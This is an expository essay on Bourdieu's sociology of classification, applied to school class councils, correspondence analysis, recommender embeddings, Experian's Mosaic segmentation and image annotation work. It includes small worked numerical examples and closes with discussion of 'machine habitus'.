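Schools issue official classifications more often than most institutions, and their staff reach many of them by talking. *School vocational counselling is not always synonymous with educational demotion*, an article in the University of Liège's magazine, reproduces part of a class council, a meeting where teachers decide what a pupil should do next. The maths teacher said that one girl was neither interested nor motivated, and that her parents "do the salsa and have been on television". Everyone laughed. The religion teacher suggested technical or vocational education because of her attitude, the assistant director announced the grade, and the meeting moved on to the next pupil. The teachers' remarks resembled those at the fête committee until the announcement turned them into a decision about the girl's education. The comment about her parents presumably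 did not go on her record.

Bourdieu and De Saint Martin (1975), in *Les catégories de l'entendement professoral*, studied written judgements of this sort. A philosophy teacher had kept a card on each pupil in a preparatory class, which trains students for the entrance examinations of France's elite colleges. The comments used a small set of adjectives, including "vulgar", "mediocre", "serious", "sincere", "subtle" and "cultivated". Bourdieu and De Saint Martin concluded that these words served to classify pupils socially, although they sounded like assessments of philosophy. In Rujas's (2022) summary, teachers judged the work of students from different social backgrounds differently without realising it.

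They then looked at a very different set of judgements, the obituaries of former students of the École normale supérieure, the college that trained much of France's intellectual elite, including Bourdieu. The obituaries confirmed the pattern, describing these people in the same kind of vocabulary that had been used about them as students.

Bourdieu used the study again in *The State Nobility* (1989), his book on elite colleges. In it, he describes the school as a device that takes in pupils already sorted by society and sorts them by academic merit into much the same order. This can happen without anyone cheating, because pupils arrive with different amounts of cultural capital and teachers respond to how they write and speak. A teacher would be ashamed to mark a girl down for being a shopkeeper's daughter, but can call her essay "mediocre" in good conscience and write that word on a card.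 Teachers are also products of the device. They reached their posts by doing well under earlier teachers who used similar adjectives, so they have little reason to doubt the words once used to praise them.

The school system sorts students by kind of capital as well as by amount. According to Wacquant (2007), in *Lendo o "capital" de Bourdieu*, the École normale supérieure drew mainly on the educated part of the upper class, while colleges that trained business leaders and engineers drew on the wealthy part. The heirs of each group could thus get a credential for their own kind of excellence. Wacquant compares the school to the medieval Church, which turned a lord's control of weapons and land into a divine right. A diploma similarly makes an advantage look like the result of talent and effort, both to people who hold a diploma and to those who don't.

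A less sinister explanation of the cards is that children of educated parents may write better philosophy essays, in which case "subtle" would be an accurate description that happens to follow social origin. Comparing comments on pupils with equal marks partly addresses this problem, but the same teacher gave the marks, so any bias in them would stay hidden. Bourdieu could also reply that the standard itself favours what some pupils learn at home. In that case, the teacher might be applying an unfair standard fairly, and training teachers to notice their prejudices would achieve little. It is also impossible to tell from one teacher's cards how common the pattern was. The obituaries help with that, although they cover only people whom the system had rated highly.

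Oliveira and Medeiros (2018), in *Categorias do juízo professoral*, looked for the same thing at a state school near Curitiba, in Brazil. They observed the class councils of four sixth-year classes over the three terms of 2015, then read the school's files on the pupils. Teachers recalled matters outside schoolwork more readily than academic progress, and family structure influenced their judgements. Their predictions about pupils also came true, perhaps because they knew the pupils well or perhaps because low expectations led to poor results. Observing the meetings could not show which. The study still suggests that social judgements enter school decisions well beyond the French elite.

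### The sociologist is also a classifier

Bourdieu classified people throughout his career as a professor in Paris. If people classify according to their social position, he did too. A second sociologist could study how his position affected his theory, but a third would then have to study how her position affected her study, and so on with no obvious end.

In *Por un historicismo racionalista*, Bourdieu (2002) complained that some philosophers had used this regress, an argument repeated in every philosophy course in France, to rule out a scientific social science in advance. *Bourdieu, ce que la sociologie peut apporter à la philosophie* explains that he believed physicists and mathematicians, too, can think only with tools that a society has made. If having such tools ruled out knowledge, it would rule out physics as well.

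Bourdieu thought that sociologists should include classifiers in what they study. Sociologists are tempted to rule on which groups really exist, and he wanted them to investigate this ambition to assign other people to classes, starting with their own profession. He did so in *Homo academicus* (1984), a study of French professors. Professors argue about how to rank academic merit, and each has some reason to prefer the criteria by which they do well.

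Before using an everyday tool such as INSEE's list of occupations, a sociologist should find out who drew it up and which groups fought over it. Bourdieu warned in *Esprits d'Etat* that anyone who studies the state risks thinking about it in categories that the state produced and taught in its schools.

Self-examination alone wouldn't stop the regress, since a biased person can examine himself in a biased way. Wacquant describes a second safeguard, whose logic I find more convincing. Bourdieu compared the results of different methods, such as surveys, historical records, interviews and direct observation, and trusted the conclusions they converged on.

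Errors that come from one person's position are less likely to appear across several methods, but they still can when the methods share a source. If a survey and an archive both use official job categories, their agreement is little evidence that those categories are good.

Bourdieu's social position shows in his work. A farmer might have written a questionnaire for *Distinction* that farmers could answer. But knowing who made a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Whoever collected the figures on teachers and shop owners, they could have shown equal numbers of museum visitors in both groups. The fact that each classifier can be classified in turn is a reason to keep checking, but it would defeat Bourdieu's argument only if he had claimed to have no social position himself.

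### A customer segment with a secret name

Online platforms offer advertisers segments of people with similar profiles. Suppose one platform has put the shop owner in a segment that its staff call "aspiring luxury drivers". Neither he nor anyone else in the segment has ever heard the name.

The segment probably meets the condition of similarity, at least for selling cars. Its members may have little else in common. A surgeon, a shop owner and a student who watches videos about sports cars could all belong to it, although they are far apart in social space. Bourdieu would expect such people to be hard to organise even if they knew about one another.

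The segment of aspiring luxury drivers has a name, but only the platform's staff and customers can use it. A salesperson can describe to a carmaker what these drivers want, but none of them has accepted the salesperson as a representative. Without a public name or a spokesperson, the members have nothing to recognise themselves in, so by Bourdieu's criteria the segment is only a class on paper.

Yet the platform can use the segment the same afternoon to decide which advertisements the shop owner sees, whereas a sociologist's class on paper changes little until other people take it up. The classification has recognised authority, but the recognition comes from advertisers, who show it by paying. The platform's software and contracts also give the classification institutional backing. Like Duby's king, the platform assigns places from outside the groups it creates, although governments can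 classify technology companies in turn.

Like the baggage limit, the segment binds people whether or not they believe in it. But passengers can read the baggage limit and repack or complain. Allais's father could stop the train only because he knew the rule about three-year-olds. The shop owner can't contest the boundary of a segment he doesn't know exists, so there is no classification struggle between him and the platform. Bourdieu's account of symbolic power only partly covers the segment, because it concerns making people see and believe in a division, and here only the advertisers have to believe in it.

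This could change if a newspaper published the segment's leaked name and membership rule. Some members might then recognise themselves, and a lawyer or campaigner could offer to speak for them. They would start with a shared grievance and perhaps nothing else in common. The platform could also rename or redraw the segment the next day, whereas a union formed around an official job title can usually expect the title to last for years.

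## Social space as geometry, from survey tables to user profiles

To put a shop owner in a segment of people who aspire to drive luxury cars, a platform has to work out whom he resembles. Bourdieu had the same problem with the answers to his questionnaire. He used correspondence analysis, a statistical technique that turns a table of counts into a map on which groups with similar tastes lie close together. Search engines, streaming services and advertisers have since applied related mathematics to words, clicks and purchases.

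### From a table to a map

Suppose a researcher asks 40 teachers and 40 shop owners whether they prefer Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* or Strauss's *Blue Danube*. The counts below are invented, but Bourdieu's questionnaire included both pieces, and the two groups did lean in these directions.

| | *Well-Tempered Clavier* | *Blue Danube* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Shop owners | 10 | 30 | 40 |
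| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The researcher first divides every count by 80, which gives proportions of 0.375 and 0.125. She then subtracts the proportion she would expect if taste were unrelated to occupation. Half the people are teachers and half prefer Bach, so the expected proportion is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in each cell. The differences are +0.125 where a group favours a piece and −0.125 where it doesn't.

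Next she scales each difference by the square root of the predicted proportion. For any cell,

s = (p − rc) / √(rc)

where p is the cell's share of the whole table, r is its row's share and c is its column's share. Here √0.25 is 0.5, so the scaled values are +0.25 and −0.25.

The last step is singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into simple patterns and orders them from strongest to weakest. Qi, Hessen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of latent semantic analysis and correspondence analysis of document-term matrices*, give the whole procedure as one equation, which in slightly simpler notation is

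R^(−1/2) (P − E) C^(−1/2) = U Σ Vᵀ

P is the table of proportions, and E is the table expected if groups and tastes were independent. R and C hold the row shares and column shares on their diagonals, with zeros elsewhere, and multiplying by their −1/2 powers divides by the square roots of those shares. On the right side of the equation, each column of U is a pattern across groups, and the matching column of V is a pattern across tastes. Σ holds the singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, and the superscript T means that V's rows and columns are swapped.

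This table contains only one pattern, which contrasts teachers and Bach with shop owners and Strauss. The entries in U are 0.707 and −0.707, those in V are the same, and the singular value is 0.5. Multiplying 0.707 × 0.5 × 0.707 gives back the 0.25 in the top left cell.

The square of the singular value, 0.25, is the inertia, which measures the table's total departure from independence. Multiplying it by the number of people, 80, gives 20, the chi-squared statistic that researchers commonly use to test whether two things are related. If taste and occupation were unrelated, a value this high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 such surveys.

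The researcher places a group on the map by dividing its entry in U by the square root of the group's share and multiplying the result by the singular value. The teachers are at +0.5 and the shop owners at −0.5. Zero represents the average person, and both groups would be there if they had answered alike. Which group gets the plus sign is arbitrary.

Among teachers, 75% prefer Bach, compared with 25% of shop owners. To calculate the distance between the groups, correspondence analysis squares the difference for each taste, divides it by the share of people who hold that taste, adds the results and takes the square root: √(0.5²/0.5 + 0.5²/0.5) = 1. The division gives a difference over a rare taste more weight than an equal difference over a common one. This weighting fits a theory in which rare tastes set people apart, but it is built into the formula and would be there even if the theory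 were false.

The tastes have positions too, +1 for Bach and −1 for Strauss, and each group sits at the weighted average of its tastes. For the teachers, that is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. By the same rule, a newcomer known only to prefer Bach sits at +1, which is 0.5 from the teachers and 1.5 from the shop owners. The researcher would guess that the newcomer teaches, and would be right about 75% of the time, since 30 of the 40 Bach lovers are teachers.

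That guess depends on the town having equal numbers of teachers and shop owners. In a town of 20 teachers and 80 shop owners, with each group's tastes unchanged, 15 teachers and 20 shop owners would prefer Bach. The woman would still lie closer to the teachers on a new map of the town, but she would more likely be a shop owner than a teacher.

### Which of Bourdieu's diagrams came from this method

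A table of two groups and two tastes yields a single axis, but Bourdieu worked with far larger tables. For one chapter of *Distinction*, he analysed the answers of 467 members of the dominant class about singers, classical music, painting, furniture, meals and the qualities they wanted in a friend. In such a table, each person has a row and each possible answer has a column, with a 1 if the person gave that answer and a 0 otherwise. Statisticians now call the analysis of such a table multiple correspondence analysis.

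The strongest axis ran from business owners, especially those in trade, to university teachers and artists. People at the teachers' end earned less, could name more composers and liked the *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while those at the business end preferred the *Blue Danube* or the singer Petula Clark. The next axis distinguished members of old bourgeois families, who had inherited furniture, from newcomers, who wanted their friends to be "determined" and their homes clean and tidy.

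Bourdieu left occupation out of the calculation, and added income, education and father's occupation to the map only after he had computed the axes from people's tastes. The match between taste and capital could therefore have failed to appear. It was also limited, since the first axis accounted for 5.8% of the inertia, or total variation, and the second for 3.6%. Such percentages are usually low, because a table of ones and zeros spreads its variation over many axes, but much of what these 467 people liked still had little to do with either axis.

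The famous diagram in *Distinction* covers two pages and places occupations among pianos, golf, hunting, Pernod and makes of car. The vertical axis shows total capital, and the horizontal axis shows the mix of economic and cultural capital. Bourdieu warned that such figures were "not plane diagrams of correspondence analyses", although he drew on several analyses to construct them. No single survey measured every kind of capital, so he combined official data on incomes, training, leisure and household spending with the 1968 census, and called the result a simplified model.

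Bourdieu asked readers to imagine three transparent sheets, one with social positions, one with lifestyles and, between them, one with the habitus that turns positions into lifestyles. He chose the diagram's axes from his theory, so the diagram illustrates the claim that the amount and mix of capital organise French society but can't test it.

### From documents to users

In 1990 Deerwester and colleagues published latent semantic analysis, a method for finding documents that match a query in meaning but use different words. Like the correspondence analysis Bourdieu used, it applies singular value decomposition to a table of counts, in this case how often each word occurs in each document. Correspondence analysis first subtracts the counts expected if rows and columns were independent, but latent semantic analysis in its basic form does not.

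The table of musical tastes shows why this matters. Applied directly to the counts, the decomposition finds two patterns, with singular values of 40 and 20. The stronger pattern accounts for 80% of the total (1,600 out of 2,000, after squaring) and puts teachers and shop owners at the same point. It reflects only that both groups have 40 members and both pieces have 40 admirers. The disagreement over Bach appears only in the weaker pattern.

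Qi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with six short documents about big cats and sports cars. One document covers both subjects, and the word "jaguar" belongs to both. The first axis of the basic method mostly reflects document length. Correspondence analysis puts the cats at one end of its first axis and the cars at the other, with "jaguar" and the mixed document in between.

In platform data, heavy users are like long documents and hit songs are like common words. Whether to remove their influence depends on the purpose. In tests by Qi and colleagues, correspondence analysis did better at sorting texts by topic and identifying their authors. But they also mention a 2013 comparison by Séguéla and Saporta in which it did worse than a weighted form of latent semantic analysis at making recommendations. A sociologist may want to remove the effect of popularity, but a shop may find it useful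 because many customers do want the hits.

Engineers can also stretch or shrink the axes to make a system work better. Qi, Hessen and van der Heijden (2023), in *Improving information retrieval through correspondence analysis instead of latent semantic analysis*, found that changing the weight of the axes usually improved searches based on correspondence analysis, though the size of the improvement depended on the dataset and the number of dimensions. Such adjustments make sense for search, but it would be odd to choose them by how well they retrieve documents if the distances are meant to describe a society.

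Many recommender systems depart further from Bourdieu's method. They give every user and item an embedding, a list of numbers giving its position in a space. Suppose the shop owner's numbers are (0.9, −0.2), a video about sports cars has (0.8, 0.1) and a jazz concert has (−0.3, 0.9). The system multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The video scores 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 and the concert −0.27 − 0.18 = −0.45, so the system shows him the video. Real embeddings are much longer, and a program finds the numbers by adjusting them until they predict past behaviour well, much as the lender's program adjusted its weights.

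A platform's records differ from a survey. In principle, everyone who answered Bourdieu's questionnaire saw the same list of singers. An empty cell in a platform's table may mean that the user dislikes jazz, or that the platform has never shown them any. Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, note that social media companies build audiences from several thousand attributes, including relationships and moral convictions, and infer some of these attributes from clicks and pictures.

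| | Bourdieu's correspondence analysis | Latent semantic analysis | Recommender embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Answers to a questionnaire | Word counts in documents | Clicks, purchases and ratings |
| Purpose | Show which tastes go together and who holds them | Find documents related in meaning | Predict what a user will choose |
| Reading the axes | The researcher interprets the strongest few | The first may reflect mostly length and frequency | Single axes often have no clear meaning |

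The last row matters most for a comparison with Bourdieu. In a system that only multiplies and adds, an engineer could rotate all users and items together by 30 degrees, and every recommendation would stay the same. The shop owner's 0.9 therefore doesn't measure anything in particular. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, describe a similar contrast for words. Singular value decomposition puts as much of the variation as possible on the first axis, then as much of the rest as possible on the second. Neural networks instead spread the variation evenly over all their dimensions, and they need 300 or more for a large collection of text.

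### Does the resemblance confirm Bourdieu's theory?

A 2026 commentary in *Big Data & Society* observes that Bourdieu and the designers of online profiling both place people and tastes in a space with many dimensions, where closeness means similarity, and that both predict tastes as probabilities. According to the commentary, Bourdieu's work played no known role in the companies' models. It concludes that the two efforts independently arrived at the same picture of social reality, which it calls a form of validation by triangulation.

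Their account of *Distinction* wrongly describes the two-page diagram as the product of multiple correspondence analysis, which Bourdieu denied. It also names the diagram's main variables as economic and social capital, when the axes concern economic and cultural capital. The argument still holds, because the maps of the 467 people did come from correspondence analysis, but it can't use the diagram, the most impressive example in the book, as support.

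A bigger difficulty is that singular value decomposition arranges any table of numbers in a space. It did so for the documents about jaguars, but that arrangement isn't evidence that big cats and sports cars compete for capital. Statisticians in Japan, France and the Netherlands developed correspondence analysis, apparently independently and for different reasons. Correspondence analysis and the profiling models share their mathematics, so their agreement is weak evidence about society.

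The success of recommender systems is better evidence. If a platform can predict the shop owner's next choice from his earlier ones, tastes must be related, as Bourdieu said. His theory also explains this relationship by the amount and mix of people's capital. But age, language, region or the influence of friends could also make tastes predictable, and a platform can use the pattern without knowing its cause.

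A real test would measure how well income, education and parents' occupations account for the main directions of variation in a large user space, compared with age, gender and place of residence. The commentary offers no such test. It acknowledges that profiling models don't reveal the social mechanisms behind the patterns, and that companies are unlikely to make their data readily usable for sociology soon.

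*Digital Habitus or Personalization Without Personality* had already compared Bourdieu's correspondence analyses with techniques from big data analytics, and its conclusion was gloomier. It argued that the newer methods are finer-grained but still reduce individuals to categories and general trends, which flattens how people understand themselves.

### Class in the language of books

The sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Evans and the economist Matt Taddy had already looked for class in an embedding space, using words instead of people. In the published version of their study (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans 2019), they trained embeddings on text from millions of books published over the twentieth century. They used word2vec, a program that learns to predict words from their neighbours, so words that occur in similar surroundings get similar positions. For example, "doctor" and "lawyer"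 can end up close together without ever appearing in the same sentence if both often occur near "work" or "office".

To measure how rich a word sounds, they subtracted the position of "poor" from that of "rich" to get a direction, then checked how closely other words pointed the same way. Suppose "rich" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "poor" at (−0.8, 0.6). The difference is (1.6, 0), which points along the first coordinate, so a word at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 and one at (−0.28, 0.96) scores −0.28. In the real embeddings, bankers and lawyers were at the rich end, and nannies and carpenters at the poor end.

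Kozlowski and colleagues compared such scores with surveys and found they matched widely shared associations. They then built similar directions for employment, status, education, cultivation, morality and gender, and followed all seven through the century. The words that marked someone as high or low class kept changing, but the relations between the dimensions were remarkably stable, except that education became closely tied to affluence, independently of its link with cultivated taste.

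This supports Bourdieu in two ways. Class in these books has several dimensions that don't reduce to money, and particular markers can lose their meaning while the structure that gives them meaning persists. But education moved closer to wealth while taste did not, which is harder to reconcile with treating the two as a single kind of capital.

The study can't show that class is the main thing organising the space, because the researchers chose its directions in advance. Subtracting "wet" from "dry" would also produce a direction. Correspondence analysis first finds the axis that explains the most variation, and the researcher then interprets it. The study also maps words rather than people, so it shows how published books associate golf or opera with wealth, but not who plays golf or whether a carpenter would accept the associations.

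### Postcodes with names

One branch of commercial profiling also borrowed openly from Bourdieu. The credit-data company Experian sells Mosaic, which classifies British households by the kind of neighbourhood they live in, among other things. According to Leeds Observatory's *Introduction to Experian Mosaic customer segmentation*, Mosaic has 15 groups and 66 more detailed types, and the city council uses it to understand the strengths and problems of different areas. The groups listed in Experian's *segmentation groups* include "City Prosperity", "Prestige Positions", "Modest Traditions" and "Municipal Tenants".

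The system's architect, Richard Webber, had earlier sorted British neighbourhoods by census statistics to understand urban deprivation. In *Designing geodemographic classifications to meet contemporary business needs*, Webber (2004) finds it ironic that a tool for distinguishing between poor areas came to be used to tell rich people apart. Marketers first took notice at a conference in 1979, where researchers showed that readers of *The Guardian* and *The Daily Telegraph* lived in different kinds of neighbourhood, even though the two papers' readerships were very similar in social grade, a ranking of occupations used by market researchers.

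This resembles the French teachers and business owners who reported equal incomes and read different newspapers. It is also better evidence of independent convergence than the mathematics. Threadgold (2025) reports in *Bourdieu in a Digitalised and Financialised World* that Webber designed Mosaic with little reference to sociological theory and drew on *Distinction* only later, after working with urban sociologists. Staff on the Australian version often had a background in cultural studies and cited Bourdieu to justify the clusters. Threadgold thinks they used him mainly to lend the product legitimacy.

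In *The Metropolitan Habitus*, Webber (2007) used commercial classifications to examine an idea he took from Bourdieu, that people in some inner-city middle-class neighbourhoods gain status through taste, while people in suburbs and small towns gain it through occupation and possessions. He compared where these neighbourhoods lie and what their residents buy and read. In the other direction, Tapp and Warren brought Bourdieu's concepts to marketers in *Field – Capital Theory and its Implications for Marketing*, and thanked both Webber and Experian staff for their help.

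Parker, Uprichard and Burrows (2007), in *Class places and place classes*, found that sociologists and marketers had reached very similar conclusions about how people with a similar habitus cluster in space. They also suggested that academic and commercial classifications might be helping to produce the clusters they describe. If a café chain opens only in "City Prosperity" postcodes, for example, people who like such cafés have one more reason to move there, and the next edition of the classification will look more accurate. Agreement between the two professions is therefore weaker evidence that the clusters exist independently of the classifications.

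By 2004, Webber wrote, lenders and insurers were using these classifications to forecast risk and to set credit limits, premiums and annuity rates. Burrows and Gane (2006), in *Geodemographics, Software and Class*, described how such categories were moving into software that sorts people and places automatically. In a pilot study, *Using GPS geo-tagged social media data and geodemographics to investigate social differences*, Chappell, Tse and colleagues used the location data on tweets to estimate where Twitter users lived, and gave each tweet a Mosaic category.

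But a neighbourhood is only a rough guide to a person. Webber mentions unpublished research in which neighbourhood predicted purchases about as well, on average, as age, income or education, and was rarely the best or worst predictor. A shop owner who lives on a street full of teachers may get the same label and advertisements as they do.

Mosaic's types are classes on paper, so two similar streets can be assigned to different types. These divisions are practical for a company that has to decide which streets get a leaflet.

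### Who is missing from the map

All these systems keep Bourdieu's idea of position. They describe the shop owner by his distance from other people or by the kind of street he lives on, and they treat his car, music and newspaper as clues to the same position. Some then reduce that position to a single score. Bourdieu considered this extremely dangerous because it treats different kinds of capital as if they had a fixed exchange rate, when that rate is one of the things people fight over. Threadgold cites Creditvidya, a start-up that used music-streaming data to help approve loans, and Lenddo, which used data on concert tickets when lending students money for textbooks. In *Bourdieu Works for the Bank*, Threadgold, Skeggs and Burrows (2026) argue that systems controlling access to finance, insurance and housing have absorbed cultural life in this way.

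Profiling keeps much less of how the shop owner classifies others. Bourdieu asked people whether they agreed that modern painting is "just slapped on anyhow", which qualities mattered least to them in a friend, and whether a photograph of a butcher's stall would be beautiful or ugly. A platform also records a kind of judgement when the shop owner skips a song, but the skip doesn't show whether he found the jazz dull, thought of the teacher on the fête committee or had to serve a customer. The platform could learn more from his comments, if he writes any, but it may not need to know his reasons to predict his next choice.

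Bourdieu's analysis included university teachers, his own profession, and put them at one extreme of its main axis. The people who build user profiles are harder to place in social space. Large language models make the classifier's position harder to identify, since *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* describes them as holding immense amounts of information without matching any obvious social location.

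Experian's analysts have social locations and postcodes, so Mosaic classifies them along with everyone else. But it classifies them as residents and customers, which doesn't explain why one group of neighbourhoods is called "Prestige Positions" and another "Municipal Tenants". A researcher could look up which Mosaic types the analysts live in, then give the same census data to people from other types and see whether they draw the same groups and choose the same names.

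## How algorithms acquire social judgements from people

Experian's analysts drew up the group "Municipal Tenants", so anyone who dislikes the name can complain to Experian. When a program labels a photograph, blame is harder to assign. One company orders the labels and writes a list of permitted answers, and workers at another company apply the list to pictures of strangers. After launch, users' clicks and corrections may change the system again. All of these people help to classify, but they hold very different positions in social space, and some don't know they are taking part.

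### Who decides what a photograph shows

Before a program can learn to recognise a face or a dented car door, someone usually has to mark and label the faces and doors in many pictures, work the industry calls annotation. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) studies this work through several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, mostly in the summer of 2019, and 24 interviews.

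The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and other very poor neighbourhoods. It paid them $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, which left them far below the poverty line. The company in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers. The freelancers were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and the company paid them by the picture. The researchers also interviewed managers at larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images in its main product.

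One order in Sofia was for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. The pictures looked like they came from somebody's phone, with selfies, a family group and a child holding a cat. In an email, the client told the annotators to draw a box around every face and label it with a sex (male or female), an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican".

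Whoever wrote that list made most of the decisions before anyone in Sofia opened a picture. The list divides East Asians into three groups, but its only term that might cover Africans is one for Americans. It has no entry for people from the Middle East, so the annotators would have had trouble classifying themselves. A woman of exactly 65 fits both "woman" and "old woman".

The researchers asked how anyone could tell from a photograph that a woman was over 65. Ali (a code name), the annotator who managed the project, seemed surprised. He zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" None of his colleagues had raised doubts with him about the faces. The company's founder said that if they had, she would have asked the client, because "we usually obey everything that they say".

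In Buenos Aires, a reviewer called Elisabeth remembered an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then decided that she "had been wrong all along". Elisabeth had better reason to give way than the schoolteacher on the fête committee, who would hardly conclude that she had been wrong about the covers band because the shop owner disagreed. At Elisabeth's company, a correct label was one the client accepted. When the researchers asked people at the annotation companies what "quality" meant, nearly all said it meant doing what the client expected.

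The Buenos Aires team once had to work without a list of categories. A large local corporation was trying out several annotation companies and asked each to count and classify the vehicles in footage of a petrol station. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and wondered whether an ambulance needed a category of its own. They were free to use their own judgement, but their quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most." Elisabeth remarked that they were not used to this kind of ambiguity.

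Annotators often didn't know what their labels were for. In another project, the Sofia team outlined the damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client and graded how severe it was. The founder believed the pictures would train an app for processing insurance claims. Ali didn't know, and hadn't asked. If the founder was right, the line between minor and severe damage could affect how much an insurer pays, so the client had a financial interest in where the line fell, and the people applying it didn't know that. The client also asked the researchers not to publish the labels, which it regarded as a competitive advantage.

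Miceli and colleagues interpret all this through Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power. The annotators took for granted that the labels described the pictures correctly and that the client knew best. Earlier research had mostly traced biased labels to the prejudices of individual annotators. Miceli and colleagues argue that the client's order matters more than an annotator's prejudices, because reviewers, team leaders and quality analysts work to remove differences between annotators.

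This complicates Bourdieu's formula. The doctor learns something about the teacher's upbringing when she calls a band vulgar, but someone who saw Ali label a face "old woman" would learn almost nothing about his. Ali's position still shapes how he classifies, but only because it requires him to apply other people's categories. A stranger reading the finished labels would learn more about the client than about Ali, perhaps including which countries the client had in mind.

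The study has some limits. The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies, where they expected tensions over power to be most visible. On a crowdsourcing platform with no team leader to ask, annotators' own views could count for more. Most of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, the language of the interviews, so they may have said "it's easy" partly because they lacked the vocabulary to express doubt. The researchers also didn't measure how much the labels varied. A later study could give the same faces to workers from different backgrounds under two sets of instructions, and check whether the labels changed more with the workers or with the instructions.

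### Data that nobody meant as a label

In unsupervised learning, programs group cases by similarity without labelled examples. Bechmann and Bowker argue in *Unsupervised by any other name* that human knowledge enters this seemingly autonomous work too, and that researchers should identify where. For instance, an analyst might decide which records to include, how many groups the program should form and what to call them.

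*What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* describes programmers of music recommendation systems who openly argue that knowing and caring about music makes them better at their job because it shapes the important choices they make. In Bourdieu's terms, they present their cultural capital as a professional qualification. Their taste affects what millions of people hear, including people who don't share it.

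Other people contribute without choosing anything. In the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society's *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a recorded conversation, the sociologist Massimo Airoldi describes an art project in Tor Pignattara, a multicultural and rather disadvantaged neighbourhood of Rome. Two artists put a simple chatbot on a tablet and wheeled it through the streets in a stroller. They had not given it a large collection of text beforehand, so it learned Italian from the residents, including their particular way of talking. A copy that spent the same months in a rich neighbourhood would have learned to speak differently.

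Airoldi thinks his own Spotify history also reflects his position in society, though it looks personal. The social positions a system learns from depend on who uses the service that supplies its data. Fourcade and Johns (2020), in *Loops, ladders and links*, cite research showing that Twitter's users were disproportionately young, urban and from minorities. A program that learned about public opinion from their tweets would have had relatively little data from elderly farmers, whom Bourdieu's questionnaire also missed, though for a different reason.

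Once a system is running, it also influences the data it learns from. Airoldi's example is YouTube's list of related videos, as it worked around 2015. The site treated two videos as related if many people watched both in one session, but according to research he had read, about 70% of all views came from those same recommendations.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 people watch a video about sports cars. Without any recommendation, 110 of them next watch a boxing match and 90 watch a jazz concert. The site then starts recommending boxing because it is more popular, and 70% of viewers, or 140 people, follow the recommendation. The other 60 choose in the same proportions as before, 33 for boxing and 27 for jazz. Boxing now leads by 173 to 27 instead of 110 to 90, though nobody's taste has changed. Anyone who reads the new records as a survey of taste will conclude that people who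 like sports cars dislike jazz.

Real systems repeat this cycle many times, alongside other systems that do the same. David Beer calls the result a recursive society and doubts that researchers can easily separate what people would have done anyway from what earlier rounds of sorting led them to do. This is also a problem for the idea that user data reveal a person's position, because the shop owner's viewing history reflects both his position and what the site has shown him.

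After training a large language model, developers adjust it in a further stage called fine-tuning. They often pay people to compare the model's answers, then shift it towards the answers those people prefer. *Autocompleting inequality*, which analyses developers' published documents, finds that human judgement at this stage alters how the models reproduce inequality. It also argues that commercial imperatives are the most important values behind the adjustments. If so, the people who compare answers may be in much the same situation as Ali, with a company's guidelines in place of a client's email.

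### Where the habitus is supposed to be

Airoldi (2022), in *Machine Habitus*, turned these observations into a theory. He defines machine habitus as the "cultural dispositions and propensities encoded in a machine learning system" through socialisation by data. Malte Rödl, in a review of the book, describes the stages of this process for systems that learn from labelled examples. Designers first set up the system for a purpose, and Airoldi compares this setup to a person's genes. Training on a broad body of data then corresponds to early childhood, when people learn what is generally relevant. Later the system adapts to particular users, much as people adapt to a school or a job.

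According to a second reviewer, Guilherme Cavalcante Silva, Airoldi thinks research on algorithms has concentrated on their creators and overlooked their trainers, the people who knowingly or unknowingly supply the data. Two recommender systems with identical code would acquire different dispositions if one learned from residents of Tor Pignattara and the other from subscribers of an opera house. Airoldi also objects to treating the whole subject as a matter of bias, arguing that a sociologist who studied only people's prejudices would miss most of their culture, and that the same is true of studying machines.

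He then asks what happens when a system with such dispositions interacts with a user who has their own. The outcome depends on whether the two sets of dispositions match, how much information the system has about the user, and how much the user knows about the system. If a platform has a lot of information about the shop owner, who knows little about the platform, it can reinforce his tastes with more sports cars or nudge him towards something new. If the shop owner understands how the platform works, or it has little information about him, the two may shape the results together, or he may find its suggestions useless.

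Two years earlier, Romele and Rodighiero had introduced a related concept in *Digital Habitus or Personalization Without Personality*. They call machine-learning algorithms "habitus machines", meaning that these systems produce and reproduce habitus in their users. One of their examples is the dating app Tinder, which used to score its users' desirability and match people with similar scores. By controlling whom they saw, the app adjusted users' hopes to their chances, much as habitus does in Bourdieu's account. Tinder has since said it no longer relies on the score.

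The caretaker in the concert society example may remember some of the refusals that taught him his limits, but a Tinder user who never saw the profiles of more desirable people had no such refusals to remember.

The phrase "personalization without personality" comes from a distinction made by the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, for whom personality gives an individual's development its coherence and style. According to Romele and Rodighiero, a profiling system breaks a person into separate tendencies and groups these with similar tendencies in other people. It can recommend a boxing match to the shop owner without ever representing how boxing, his car and his newspaper are related in his life. They admit that they leave aside how users shape their own digital habitus. They also argue mainly from how the systems work and how the results look when mapped, so their claim that profiling flattens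 people's understanding of themselves still needs evidence from users.

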